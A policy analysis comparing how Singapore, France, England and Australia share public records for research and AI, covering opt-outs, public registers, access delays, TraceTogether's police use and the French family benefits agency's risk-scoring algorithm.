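The government has a stronger case where people have a reason to hide information. SAFER, the unit that looks for signs of child abuse, couldn't do its work if a violent parent could remove the family's records. Emergencies are another difficult case. Lee (2026) reported in *Bill on sharing of citizen data passed in Parliament* Lau's argument that contact details may be out of date and that seeking consent case by case is impractical in urgent or large-scale situations. That is a good reason not to ask everyone beforehand,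 but a weaker reason to refuse an opt-out, because the agency would have to act only on the objections it receives.

### How far opting out distorts the data: England

Since May 2018, patients in England have had a single national opt-out that stops the National Health Service (NHS) from using their confidential records for most research and planning. Singapore considers such an opt-out infeasible.

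In May 2021 the UK government announced a central database of coded records from general practitioners (GPs). Many people thought the government was not being open enough, and campaigners urged patients to opt out. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, found that about 1.34 million patients opted out between the end of May and the end of June. The opt-out rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97% of registered patients, then levelled off, reaching 5.40% by January 2024. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* gives the same percentage for November 2024. Most of the increase therefore came suddenly, after the government handled the announcement badly, rather than gradually.

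Opt-out rates varied widely. In June 2021 the rate was 2.31% in Doncaster and 11.35% in Oldham. It was 6.37% among people in their thirties and 2.77% among those aged ninety or over, and women opted out more often than men. Tazare and colleagues found no clear link between opting out and an area's deprivation. Earlier research found higher rates among Black people than among White and Asian people, which would matter to a developer whose model needs enough examples from every group.

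Losing 5% of records at random does little harm. Tazare and colleagues consider a hypothetical study that uses a year's records for 10 million adults to detect a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With complete records, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out and to 71% if 20% do.

Bias is a more serious worry, because people may opt out for reasons related to the subject of the study. If people with anxiety and people with the rare cancer both opt out more often than others, a study of the people who remain may find a false link between the two conditions.

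To illustrate how large the error might be, suppose that 5% of people with neither condition opt out, along with 15% of those with only one and 25% of those with both. Suppose also that the conditions are unrelated, so the odds ratio, a measure of association, is exactly 1. Among the people who remain, the odds ratio would be 0.95 × 0.75 ÷ (0.85 × 0.85), or about 0.99, a difference few researchers would consider meaningful.

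Opt-outs distort head counts more than they distort patterns in the data. If one person in ten has anxiety, the same opt-outs would remove 16% of the cancer patients, and a hospital that planned its beds from the remaining records would plan too few. Lau's worry about under-provision is therefore reasonable, but it applies less to most AI models, which look for patterns. An agency that holds the full records can also correct a count by supplying the true total.

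Nobody knows how much opt-outs distort the data in England, because researchers can't examine the records of people who have opted out. medConfidential (2026), a British privacy group, argues that opt-outs have no material effect, but its evidence is thin. It says that projects that look for damage and find none rarely publish that result, and that researchers would have loudly reported any damage to the records they used during the pandemic. Its polling figures are more interesting, and awkward for both sides. Around 20% of people believe they have opted out, several times the share who actually have. When pollsters describe the NHS's rules neutrally, almost half of people say they would opt out.

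England's low opt-out rate may thus partly reflect people's ignorance of the rules and a clumsy procedure. France Assos Santé considers the fear of mass opt-outs unjustified and also wants much better information for patients. The English polls suggest that better information could raise the opt-out rate. But people often don't do what they tell pollsters, and the rate rose by only about two percentage points at the height of the 2021 publicity.

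Not everyone who opts out opposes research. In a British survey, Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 64% of those who had opted out were confident that the NHS had strong protections, compared with an average of 52%. They were also more likely than average to support using patient data to develop digital tools. If they want control, more specific choices, such as sharing with universities but not companies, might keep some of their records in use.

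### A public register, and Australia's experience

Tiong's first request was for a public register, because people can't object to a use of their data they haven't heard of. The government would publish every direction to share data with a private organisation, listing the categories of data, the recipient, the purpose and the duration. It wouldn't have to notify anyone of individual transfers. Tiong expected ministers to issue few such directions, so the register would take little work. He based part of his case on TraceTogether, the Covid contact-tracing system whose data the police could obtain despite official assurances.

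Lau replied that it could be challenging to list the partners in detail because agencies work with many of them, often on an ad hoc basis, and the partnerships change so much. The government would consider the idea again once it had enough experience of the new rules. In the meantime, people with concerns could ask the agency or the partner.

This is hard to reconcile with the amendment's own safeguards, since every further authorisation has to state the purpose, the data and the recipients. A register could simply list those authorisations. If partnerships change too quickly to be listed, they also change too quickly to be authorised this way, unless officials draft the authorisations very broadly. Some entries would have to stay secret, for instance to avoid warning people under investigation, but the government could write exceptions for those.

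Asking the agency doesn't help someone who has no reason to suspect that a company has her file. If she knew which company it was, she could probably use the PDPA to ask it what it had done with her data. The ministry knows which company has the file, but the PDPA gives her no right to ask the ministry.

Tiong's model was Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022, which allows federal agencies to share data with accredited users, meaning government bodies and universities that have shown they can handle data safely. The parties must sign an agreement that explains how the project serves the public interest, and they cannot share data until the agreement is on a register. The National Data Commissioner, an independent official, maintains and publishes the register.

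The Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), conducted by the economist Stephen King for the finance minister, counts only eight agreements on the register. All were between federal bodies and covered a single dataset about disability. Agencies had agreed to no other request under the Act. Yet in a 2024 survey, 19 federal agencies reported more than 11,000 data sharing agreements outside it, so a citizen reading the register would have learned about less than 0.1% of the agreements.

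King concluded that the Act had failed to achieve its objectives. He blamed its complexity and the fact that agencies could refuse any request or use older, more familiar laws instead. He did not blame the register, and he wanted the law to require agencies to supply information about all their data sharing, whichever law they used. Singapore would face the same problem to a lesser degree. Its agencies will still be able to share data by consent or under other laws, but they will have less reason to because the amendment offers an easier route.

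The Australian Act is also a poor precedent for a list of private recipients, because it doesn't allow any. The government dropped private and foreign organisations from the scheme to get the bill through Parliament. Even non-profit medical institutes can't apply. One of them, the Murdoch Children's Research Institute, runs a study of children's health in the state of Victoria. Nearly 125,000 people have agreed to let it link their data, including their Medicare records, but the institute still doesn't know whether it will get access. The participants had the choice that critics ask for and gave their consent, but they couldn't make the agencies share the data.

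Australia's experience better supports Tiong's request for a formal public review within five years, covering the directions, the data shared and the safeguards. The Australian Act required a review after three years, and that review publicly concluded that the Act was not working. The Act expires on 1 April 2027 unless Parliament intervenes, and King advised keeping it only if Parliament amended it substantially. According to the Department of Finance's official briefing, *Data Availability and Transparency (DAT) Act* (2026), the government was still preparing its response in May 2026. Lau's closing speech did not commit Singapore to a review.

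### What French public bodies publish

For health data, France already has something like Tiong's register in the Health Data Hub's public directory of projects. In 2024 the patients' federation France Assos Santé complained that the directory lacked results and news of progress, did not clearly explain patients' rights, and was hard to read because it mixed projects using the SNDS with the far more numerous projects under MR-004. The directory is also getting longer, since the number of projects the Hub supports grew by more than 60% in a year, according to its *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025).

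The Hub seems to accept part of the criticism. In a joint presentation with the federation, France Assos Santé (2025), it agreed that informing people means more than making information accessible. The two bodies recommended getting people interested, adapting messages to what they already know, and repeating them through several channels. The federation would like to use Mon Espace Santé, the state's online health record, to reach patients individually.

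A directory that few patients read can still be useful. Few people read company accounts, but journalists and creditors do, and managers behave differently because of it. A patients' association that finds a doubtful project in the French directory can protest on behalf of people who have never heard of the project, whereas an association in Singapore would need someone to tell it about the project first.

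### A share of the benefit

Critics also want the people who supplied the data to gain from it. Tiong asked for guarantees of service quality, lower costs passed on to users, published outcomes, and a share of any future income from the data. He also asked whether any part of government would argue for citizens' interest in these gains. Lau answered that the purposes in the PSGA already ensure that citizens benefit, and that agencies would never share data for a partner's commercial benefit. Lau's answer rules out selling the data but leaves out how the government will measure or report the benefits.

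Paying people individually for their data makes little sense. If a company paid a million euros to use the SNDS, each of the nearly 69 million people in it would receive less than two cents. France Assos Santé also opposes payments to patients. It wants researchers to report their results, and it has suggested giving companies access to health data only if they offer the resulting products at a fair price.

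A condition on price is attractive but would be difficult to apply. A company asking for data to study an illness often has no product yet, and nobody can say how much of a later drug's value came from French records. The condition might work better for software, where the data contributes more directly. French hospitals could, for example, ask for a discount on the readmission model, which their own patients' records made possible. The European Health Data Space may leave less room for this after 2029, because it sets common conditions for permits and links fees to the cost of supplying data.

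### Different rules for companies and ministries

Critics in Singapore gained a new argument on 20 July 2026, when the PDPC (2026) published guidance on using personal data in generative AI. Xinhua's *Singapore requires consent for reuse of user data in GenAI development* (2026) reported that organisations would need users' consent before reusing their data to develop generative AI models.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that a company should first consider whether deemed consent applies, where the law treats a person as having agreed, or an exception such as those for research and business improvement. It needs actual consent only if neither applies. The guidance is advisory, but it interprets binding duties under the PDPA.

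A company that does need consent can't rely on a general statement that it may use data for "new product development" if it plans to train or fine-tune a model on a large scale. Users must be able to understand which data the company will use, how it will use them and what the model does. The PDPC also encourages companies to explain how users can decline or withdraw consent. A company may not require consent as a condition of service beyond what is reasonable to provide that service.

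None of this applies to a ministry, because the PDPA's consent rules don't cover public agencies.

| Who trains a model in Singapore | What it needs | What the individual can do |
|---|---|---|
| A bank, on its customers' messages | Consent after a specific notice, unless deemed consent or an exception applies | Decline or withdraw, if the bank relies on consent; ask for access and correction |
| A ministry, on its own records | One of the seven purposes in the PSGA | Raise a concern with the ministry |
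| A company, on records from a ministry | A minister's further authorisation and a contract | Raise a concern with the ministry or the company, if she knows about the sharing |

The guidance seems to offer little protection even when a private company trains a model on government records. It concerns "user data", meaning data that people give to an organisation or generate by using its services. Records that a ministry passes to a contractor don't obviously fit that description. The PDPA also already allows an organisation to receive data without consent when another law authorises it. The ministry would have to put any notice or opt-out into the contract.

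This arrangement reverses the critics' principle. Someone who dislikes her bank's notice can change banks, but she can't change tax offices, and the tax office doesn't have to give her a notice. The government's best defence is that a ministry serves public purposes and answers to Parliament, while a bank seeks profit. That is a fair reason to let ministries do without consent, but not to tell people less. Notifying people would not leave gaps in the data, and the government already expects private companies to explain plainly what their models do with people's data.

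## The case for quicker access, and what shared data has produced

Advocates of quicker access worry that people come to harm when the state shares data too slowly. For example, patients may keep taking a medicine whose side effects nobody has noticed yet. French auditors have measured how long researchers wait for data, but not the harm the delays cause.

### The harm that delay can do

Suppose a new medicine causes a serious reaction in one user in 10,000 and a million people take it each year. A study of insurance claims could find the link. If researchers wait ten months for the claims, and regulators would have acted as soon as they saw the result, the delay leads to about 83 more serious reactions. Those patients won't know that a study was waiting, so they won't complain, whereas a leak of the same records would bring letters to patients, newspaper stories and perhaps an inquiry.

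In Singapore, an official who recklessly discloses data can go to prison, while one who delays a request for six months probably risks little more than a complaint. This gives officials a reason to be slow. Rules that look careful may do more harm overall than looser rules that sometimes go wrong. It is hard to tell when they do, because nobody counts the studies that never happened, and people often don't find out that someone has misused their record.

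In France, the most urgent drug-safety work probably avoids the wait for data access. Since 2018 the medicines agency and the CNAM, the national health insurance fund, have run a joint research group called EPI-PHARE, which estimates how often treatments cause harm. The group had published about thirty articles in international journals by the end of 2023, according to *La Sécurité sociale* (2024), the yearly social security report by the Cour des comptes, the national auditors. About thirty public bodies or types of body also have permanent access to the SNDS. The argument about delay is therefore strongest for start-ups, researchers without permanent access, and questions that no public body has thought to ask.

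### How long French applicants wait

In 2023 three ministers asked a group led by Jérôme Marchand-Arvier to lay the groundwork for a new policy on reusing health data. The group's report, *Fédérer les acteurs de l’écosystème pour libérer l’utilisation secondaire des données* (Marchand-Arvier, Allassonniere and colleagues, 2023), attributed the wait of 10 to 12 months for CNAM data partly to growing demand. The median wait had risen by 56% between 2020 and 2022. The CNAM supplied data to 35 projects in 2018 and 165 in 2023, and requests had become more complicated. Some applicants gave up, and some French companies and researchers preferred data from the United States, Israel or the United Kingdom.

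A July 2023 report by the Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, gave the same range for the CNAM's part and an average of 18 months for the whole procedure.

The Cour des comptes calculated that the CNIL took 74 days on average to decide, and that the CNAM's part of the process took 228 days for private research and 284 for public research. These figures are lower than the other estimates, probably because they go back to 2017, before the waits grew. But in December 2023, 110 projects that the CNIL had authorised in 2022 or earlier were still waiting for data, more than two and a half years after applying. A French doctorate is meant to take about three years, so a student in that queue could run out of funding before the data arrived.

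The auditors compared France with UK Biobank, a British research database that supplied data in under four months in 2022. France Assos Santé rightly calls the comparison unfair, because UK Biobank covers 500,000 volunteers and has far fewer variables than the SNDS. Finland, where a public agency gives access to national health records, is a closer match. Access there took six to eleven months, so the French average of 18 months still looks slow.

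### Would fewer authorisations help?

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, led by Aghion and Bouverot, wanted fewer prior authorisations for health data. According to the English version of its report, *AI* (2024), a project that departs even slightly from one of the CNIL's rulebooks can no longer use the simplified route and may need up to three authorisations.

The commission also wrote that simplified procedures remained the exception. This is truer of research using the SNDS than of French health research as a whole. In 2025 the Plateforme des données de santé registered 2,479 projects under simplified procedures, compared with 340 that applied through its desk. But 2,279 of the simplified projects used MR-004, which generally excludes the SNDS.

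The auditors' averages support the patients' federation's point that the reviews are a small part of the wait. The CNIL and the CNAM together took an average of 302 days for private research and 358 for public research. The CNIL took 74 of those days in each case, between a fifth and a quarter of the total. Without the CNIL's review, applicants would still have waited seven to nine months for the CNAM.

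A better argument for abolition is that the CNIL's decision seems to change little. The auditors noted that the authorities always follow the ethics committee's opinion. If so, applicants wait 74 days for an answer they could have predicted. However, the CNIL can attach security conditions, and people probably prepare better applications when they expect its scrutiny. The MR-008 rulebook already offers a compromise by letting a project start once the committee approves it, and France could extend that approach to more kinds of study.

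Applicants have a simpler complaint about the CNAM. After the CNIL authorises a project, the CNAM checks again which data the project needs and how many years of history. The CNAM has some reason to be strict, since France Assos Santé says that users systematically ask for more history than they can justify. But two official checks of the same question are hard to defend. The auditors suggested that the CNAM could relax its check. Patients would lose little protection, because the CNIL's check would remain.

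Safeguards did contribute to the CNAM's backlog in another way. Under the 2019 reform, the Health Data Hub was supposed to hold its own copy of the SNDS and supply applicants directly. But the Hub chose Microsoft to host its platform, the CNIL had reservations about confidentiality, and in January 2022 the Hub withdrew its request for permission to hold the copy. The CNAM therefore continued to supply nearly everyone, using computer systems that it said could not handle the requests quickly. The dispute kept out a second supplier for years, whether or not the CNIL was right about the risk.

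Slow rule-making also blocked access. In May 2022 the government listed ten medical databases for linking with the SNDS, but users couldn't access them until ministers updated a security standard from 2017, which they did only in May 2024. Nobody had decided that the databases were too sensitive to share, so patients gained little from the two-year delay.

Other delays had little to do with privacy, and abolishing an authorisation would not change the practices that caused them. Marchand-Arvier and colleagues found that institutions holding data often wanted to keep control over "their" databases, partly for fear of losing scientific credit or income. They also charged for access under many different pricing models, which prolonged negotiations.

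### Whether the waits have shortened

The Hub helped with 192 SNDS extractions in 2022, 295 in 2024 and 283 in 2025, so capacity has grown by almost half since 2022 but has stopped rising. In 2025 the Hub received 301 applications for projects that needed CNIL authorisation, some of which it redirected or found incomplete. The queue may have stopped growing without getting much shorter. France Assos Santé reports that waits have fallen but gives no new average. In its report for 2025, the Hub still named shortening delays as one of its main challenges.

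The biggest planned improvement is behind schedule. In July 2025 the French Ministry of Health promised in *The French National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence and Health Data* (2025) that a copy of the SNDS on a temporary host would serve its first projects from summer 2026. The later timetable put the first extraction in May 2027. In February 2026 the government dropped the temporary host and chose to move straight to a permanent one, which its experts expected to take about as long and cost less. Hela Ghariani, the Hub's director, told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale in April 2026 that the infrastructure would be ready by the end of 2026 or early 2027. The Hub would also need the CNIL's authorisation to run the copy.

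The Hub has published records of 1,100 artificial patients that reproduce the structure of the SNDS, so teams can write and test their programs while their applications are processed, then run them when the real data arrive. Projects that link hospital files with the SNDS are among the slowest, and in 2025 the Hub opened a tool for them that removes duplicates automatically and shows each data holder how far the matching has progressed.

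### Singapore's extra month

The Singapore government cites the education ministry's 2023 survey of parents as an example of needless delay. According to Lau, officials spent an extra month checking whether the survey met the tests for public interest or for an exception to consent, because the PSGA didn't explicitly cover an agency's use of its own data.

A month's delay to an opinion survey does little harm, but the case is a good example of a safeguard that causes delay and protects nobody, because the check was internal and gave parents no say. Clearer wording would solve the problem, but it could have been narrower than the amendment's, which lets agencies use their own data for any of the PSGA's seven purposes. Parliament could, for instance, have allowed agencies to contact people about the service for which they had given their details.

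The effects on social support may be more serious. Lim Chong Kin, a lawyer at Drew & Napier, told The Star that a community organisation distributing aid may need a list of eligible households, and that without it help can arrive late or miss the people who need it most. An agency that knows from an earlier programme who needs help may have to ask for consent again for a new one. When several organisations serve the same person, each needs consent, and someone who overlooks one request may get only part of the help. Officials who rely on the public interest instead of consent often face several layers of internal review, according to Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum.

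The argument is stronger for some groups than for others. Disabled adults who live alone may be difficult to reach. Lau's other example was the education ministry's work with self-help groups, charities that support pupils from particular ethnic communities. She said student data would let the groups identify pupils who need support. But schools are in regular contact with parents and could send a consent form home. Some parents would not return it, and their children might be the ones most in need, but the school could telephone those parents.

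Neither Lau nor the experts said how many people had missed help because of the old rules, or how long approvals usually took. France has published average waits, but the case for quicker access in Singapore rests on examples and professional opinion. That evidence is enough to justify clearer rules, though it can't show how much the amendment will speed up access. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, said small charities will need money and practical help to protect the data. Without that support, the delay may move from the ministry to the charities.

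### What the French projects have found

Of the 233 projects the Hub supported in 2025, 74 were new and 169 planned to use its analysis platform. The Hub sorts projects by type of partner in its headline figures, so these don't show how many involve AI. Some clearly do, since Health Data Hub (2025) reported that certain projects on its platform need graphics processors, the chips developers commonly use to train AI models.

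The auditors named three AI projects that were under way in 2024:

- Deep.Piste analyses mammograms together with SNDS data, to tell which women need closer follow-up and which could have fewer check-ups.
- Apsoren models the care of patients with head injuries, to find those at risk of poor treatment.
- Evired tries to predict which people with diabetes will lose their sight.

The auditors described what these projects hoped to do and gave no results.

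In CytologIA, a competition in the Hub's programme, a French-speaking society of blood-cell specialists and the start-up Algoscope asked teams to build models that classify white blood cells in microscope images. This task helps doctors diagnose blood diseases. Nearly 250 teams took part, and the winning models scored above 93% for classifying the images. The organisers published the models and the anonymised images for anyone to use. A hospital would still need to find out whether the software gives patients a quicker or better diagnosis.

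The Hub's best-documented findings come from studies that linked the SNDS with other data. Nothing in the Hub's account suggests that they needed AI.

- The public health agency and Ineris, an institute for industrial risks, found higher rates of childhood asthma, chronic respiratory illness, premature birth and death near industrial sites.
- Researchers in Lille linked the SNDS with a national register of kidney patients and found that social inequality strongly affects who develops kidney failure.
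- A study of the Paris region found that people exposed to more noise at night received more prescriptions for sleeping pills.

These studies are useful because they help governments decide where to investigate. They don't prove that a factory caused a particular child's asthma, since people who live near factories may also differ in income, smoking or housing. Their effect on health will depend on whether anyone reduces the noise or the pollution, so the number of studies is a poor measure of how much patients benefit.

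The public directory listed 158 projects with published results, including some that the Hub did not support. That is a small number compared with the nearly 2,500 projects that used simplified procedures in 2025 alone, although new projects need time to produce results. Faster access would probably lead to more studies, but it wouldn't by itself make researchers publish the results.

### Payments and AI in Singapore

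Singapore's clearest results are automatic payments, such as household vouchers and Workfare top-ups. Lau also listed bursaries for children from poorer families and the Majulah package, which supports older people's healthcare and retirement. During the Covid-19 pandemic, shared data helped the government calculate and pay support under the Jobs Growth Incentive, a hiring scheme, without adding paperwork for workers and businesses.

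These schemes mostly apply fixed rules to facts that the state already holds, such as a worker's age and pay. Using a machine-learning model to guess who qualifies would be worse than looking it up. In the speech, Lau credits the schemes to data sharing and names no AI system. They are therefore good evidence for sharing data between agencies, but provide almost no evidence on whether to use the same data to train AI.

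Automatic payments help people who qualify for support but never claim it, because they don't know about it or can't manage the forms. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission wanted agencies to share data for the same reason. Lau didn't estimate how many Singaporeans would have missed out if they had needed to apply. The government could find out by comparing take-up in automatic schemes and in similar schemes that require a form.

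Software that reads eye photographs is a better test of AI trained on Singapore's public health records. Ting and colleagues, in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning System for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2017), trained a system on photographs from Singapore's national screening programme for diabetic eye disease and tested it on about 72,000 later ones. It detected about 90% of the cases that needed referral to a specialist and correctly cleared about 92% of the others. This work came before the PSGA, so useful medical AI was possible without the new powers to share data. The study measured the system's accuracy and did not measure how many people kept their sight.

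A useful evaluation of SAFER, the unit that combines police, narcotics and other records to find possible child abuse, would report how many flagged families needed help, how many children the unit missed, and whether social workers reached families sooner than before. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure because abuse is rare, so even a fairly accurate system could flag many families who have done nothing wrong.

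### Which benefits needed personal records

The case for quicker access is stronger for some forms of data than for others. A payment needs a name, while most research doesn't.

| Use | Least identifying data that would work | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Workfare payments | Named records of age and pay | People receive the money without applying |
| Charity visits to disabled people | Names, addresses and relevant needs | The government's account of the old problems |
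| Eye-photograph software | Coded photographs with specialists' decisions | Accuracy on about 72,000 photographs |
| Deep.Piste | Coded mammograms linked to later care | Still under way in 2024 |
| Kidney failure study | Coded records, linked person by person | A published finding on social inequality |
| White blood cell models | Anonymised images, open to anyone | Scores above 93% in a competition |
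| Patients' associations' questions | Tables of counts | The associations got their answers |

The last row comes from a service that the Hub runs with France Assos Santé. An association asks a question, a data scientist runs the query on the SNDS, and the association gets a table. In 2025 one group learned how many people in France had leukaemia, by area and age band. Another learned how many people who had had their larynx removed were still alive, and which medical devices they used. The associations did not need patient records, but the Hub had to use them to count people, so aggregate results still depend on someone holding the detailed data.

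Some research could probably use the same service. A study of noise and sleeping pills might work with only the number of prescriptions in each neighbourhood, though adjusting for age and illness would then be harder. Deep.Piste could not use it, because its model needs data linking each woman's mammogram to what happened to her afterwards.

Governments could reward applicants who ask for less identifiable data by answering them sooner. The European Health Data Space seems to do the opposite. The French Ministry of Health reads the regulation as allowing up to nine months for an anonymised answer and up to eight for access to pseudonymised records, so an applicant in a hurry would have no reason to choose the option that exposes patients least.

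## Whether data collected for one purpose is used for another

Advocates of quicker access and privacy critics agree that reuse needs limits, but they disagree about whether the limits hold once the police or a ministry wants the data for another purpose. Singapore's Covid contact-tracing system and the French family benefits agency's risk scores are good tests, because in both cases people had given the state their data for one reason and officials had another use for it.

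### TraceTogether, from assurance to statute

The Singapore government launched the TraceTogether phone app in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged coded Bluetooth signals when they were near each other, and each phone kept a record of these exchanges for 25 days. If a user caught Covid-19, officials sent them a PIN, which the user entered to upload the record so that contact tracers could warn people who had been nearby. The government later gave out small tokens that did the same without a phone.

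In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the Smart Nation programme, said that TraceTogether data was "purely for contact tracing, period", a statement Tiong quoted in Parliament in 2026. The assurance was wrong when he gave it, because section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order people to hand over documents and other things needed for an investigation, and nothing exempted TraceTogether.

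According to Balakrishnan's later account, reported by the news site Mothership, a member of the public asked him in late October 2020 whether he was certain that the police would not use the data in a murder case. His staff checked and told him that the Code applied and that the police had already asked for the data once. Ministers then held several rounds of discussion on whether to exempt the data. In early December, about a month into this review, the MP Christopher de Souza filed a parliamentary question on the subject. On 4 January 2021 the government told Parliament that the police could obtain the data.

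On 2 February, 29 days later, Parliament passed an amendment to the Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act. It overrode the Code and allowed the police to use personal contact-tracing data only when investigating seven categories of serious offence:

- terrorism
- killings and attacks that cause life-threatening injuries
- drug trafficking that carries the death penalty
- kidnapping
- rape and other serious sexual offences
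- offences involving dangerous weapons or corrosive substances
- escape from custody by someone likely to cause imminent harm

Officials who used the data for any other purpose risked a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars and two years in prison. Investigators could no longer request it for burglary or tax fraud cases.

Balakrishnan defended the exceptions by asking which MP would refuse if the parents of a kidnapped child found the child's token and begged the police to unlock it. This is a good argument for allowing access for a short list of grave crimes, as Parliament did, but not for the much wider power that applied before. He also said nobody would have been debating the matter if he had added "subject to prevailing legislation" to his June 2020 statement. The phrase would have made the statement accurate, but few users would have guessed that it referred to police access.

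The assurance failed without any official having to break the law, because the police had statutory authority and a minister's statement cannot override a statute. The PSGA's seven purposes for sharing data played no part in the episode. Lau's 2026 promise about partners' commercial benefit could not override a statute either.

The government later promised to delete the data after the pandemic. It did so when it closed the system in early 2023, except for the records connected with a single murder case.

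### Broken trust, or a system that worked

Tiong raised the TraceTogether episode in January 2026 to argue for a public register of data sharing. He said the backlash came from people who didn't object to police work but felt misled, and that lost trust in a government is hard to rebuild. Lau replied that the government had come to Parliament, explained the position and clarified the law, and that Parliament had then restricted police use. "So the system worked as it should", she said. She added that Singaporeans had kept using TraceTogether, and said this did not fit the description of a fiasco.

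The usage figures partly support her. By the day of the disclosure, about 78% of residents had the app or a token. Balakrishnan told Parliament that over the following month 350 people had asked the government to delete their data, while 390,000 had joined. Later in 2021, participation passed 90% of residents.

The number of TraceTogether users is a poor measure of trust, because the system was becoming hard to avoid. In October 2020 the government had announced that people would need it to enter many public places, and from May 2021 they needed it for shopping centres, schools and workplaces. Residents who had lost faith in the government would still have carried a token to buy groceries. Deletion requests are also a poor measure of distrust, because switching the app off was easier than requesting deletion. MPs had asked Balakrishnan about people who downloaded the app and then disabled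 it, and a count of users would have included them.

Surveys don't strongly support either side. In Edelman's yearly Trust Barometer, about three-quarters of Singaporean respondents trusted the government in both late 2020 and late 2021, so a general collapse of trust is unlikely. However, the question is about the government as a whole, and someone can trust a government to run hospitals and still doubt its promises about data. A survey that asked the same people about TraceTogether before and after January 2021 would be stronger evidence, but there doesn't seem to be one.

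Lau is therefore probably right that most people accepted the explanation and the new law. Her account of the government's openness is weaker because it starts in January. The minister had known since late October that his assurance was false, but the public did not find out for about ten weeks, while the government was urging everyone to join. He says he always intended to return to Parliament, but he discovered the error only because of a stranger's question, and an MP's question partly determined when he disclosed it. Tiong's register is meant to address this weakness, although a register of data shared with private organisations would not have listed a police power in the Criminal Procedure Code.

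### How the French benefits agency scores households

In the French case, the data never had to leave the agency that collected it, and no promise was broken. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) is the national family benefits agency, separate from the CNAM, which runs health insurance. Cnaf's press kit *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) reports that its 101 local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households, or 32 million people, almost half the population. They paid out 108.6 billion euros in 2024, including family allowances, housing aid, the minimum income (RSA) and a top-up for low-paid workers.

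To receive this money, people tell the agency about their income, partner, children and housing. Since the early 2010s, the agency has also used this information to decide whom to check. According to a court application published by the social workers' association ANAS, the system gives each beneficiary a "risk score" every month, using data on the claimant and on their partner and children.

The score comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The program adds or subtracts a coefficient for each characteristic of a household, and a formula converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In a question to the government, the deputy Balanant reported that the coefficients in the version La Quadrature du Net had analysed ran from −0.81 to +0.89. Raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives its odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the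 odds of a problem. The highest coefficient multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and the lowest cuts them by more than half.

In January 2026 the agency introduced a new version, which estimates the risk that a household was overpaid by more than 600 euros over six months, whether through fraud or an honest mistake. It uses one equation with 17 variables for months before the agency began pre-filling part of people's income declarations, and another with 11 variables for the months since. La Quadrature du Net's court brief *Mémoire en observations* (2026) lists many of the published odds ratios.

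| Characteristic | Months before pre-filled declarations | Months since |
|---|---|---|
| Top-up for low-paid workers averaging over 250 euros a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| All benefits together averaging over 1,400 euros a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| All benefits together averaging 200 to 1,400 euros a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| A child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to the minimum income in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
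| A partner who does not work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Odds ratios multiply, so several modest ones can produce a high score. In an invented example, one partner in a couple works for low pay and the other does not work. They have a 20-year-old at home and receive 260 euros a month in top-up and 500 euros in benefits altogether. Under the newer equation, their odds of a large overpayment are 1.3 × 2.1 × 1.8 × 2.6, or nearly 13, times those of a household with none of these characteristics. If that household has a 1% chance of a large overpayment, the couple has a chance of about 11%. A household on twice the minimum wage that is otherwise the same as the 1% household has a chance of about 0.4%.

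### The duty to disclose, and how the weights came out

A French agency that uses an algorithm to help make a decision about a person must tell that person. If the person asks, it must also explain how far the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where they came from, the weights it applied to the person's case, and the operations it carried out. Agencies with more than fifty staff must publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for such decisions. The 2016 Law for a Digital Republic introduced these duties, which apply even where the algorithm uses no personal data, according to a report on the public information site Vie publique. Agencies can withhold some information, including anything that would hamper the detection of offences.

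The duty fits an algorithm that calculates a tax bill better than one that selects files for inspection. If an inspector finds an overpayment, the agency demands repayment based on the inspector's findings, not the score. The agency can therefore argue that the algorithm made no decision, and a household can be checked without learning that its score prompted the check.

La Quadrature du Net used the more general right to obtain administrative documents, which includes source code. The agency had already published a statement and the CNIL's opinion online, but La Quadrature du Net (2022) complained that they contained little or nothing about the variables and their weights, and asked for the details. The commission on access to administrative documents gave its opinion on the case in December 2022. In 2023 the agency released parts of the 2010 and 2014 versions but continued to withhold the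 one it was using.

Agencies' usual argument for such secrecy, that people who know the weights will game them, is weak here because most of the variables are facts such as a child's age or the amount of a benefit. A household could lower its score only by changing its circumstances or by lying to the agency, which is the kind of fraud the checks exist to find. On 15 January 2026 the agency published the source code of its new model. La Quadrature's brief points out that five days later the agency was still defending the secrecy of the current code in court, without mentioning that it had just released it.

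On 28 January 2026, La Quadrature again asked for the 2018 model, the version in use when the case began. It had received no reply when it filed its brief two days later. Ministers may not have known much about the algorithm either. When the deputy Balanant asked for a clear list of the variables, the government began its reply by explaining that it had obtained the algorithm's main characteristics.

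*L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025), an empirical study of the disclosure right, concludes that the right has little practical effect. It describes the benefits case as exceptional in France, where one rarely hears of people contesting decisions made with the help of algorithms. An ordinary claimant would have needed to know that the score existed, write to the agency, go to the commission and then read the code. La Quadrature had the staff and patience to do this, but more than three years still passed between its first request and the publication of a version of the code in use.

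### What the scores do to poorer households

In November 2023 La Quadrature published its analysis of the old code. Having a low income, being unemployed, receiving the minimum income and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised a household's score, as did working while receiving the disabled adults' allowance. The association concluded that the agency was singling out the poorest people for inspection.

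The agency responds that its 2026 model excludes nationality, gender, address, place of residence, records of earlier checks and records of how people use their online accounts. It kept economic circumstances, which it considers unavoidable because most of its benefits depend on them. It adds that an inspector still decides whether to open a check and can consider other information, and that the algorithm prompts under 1% of all checks.

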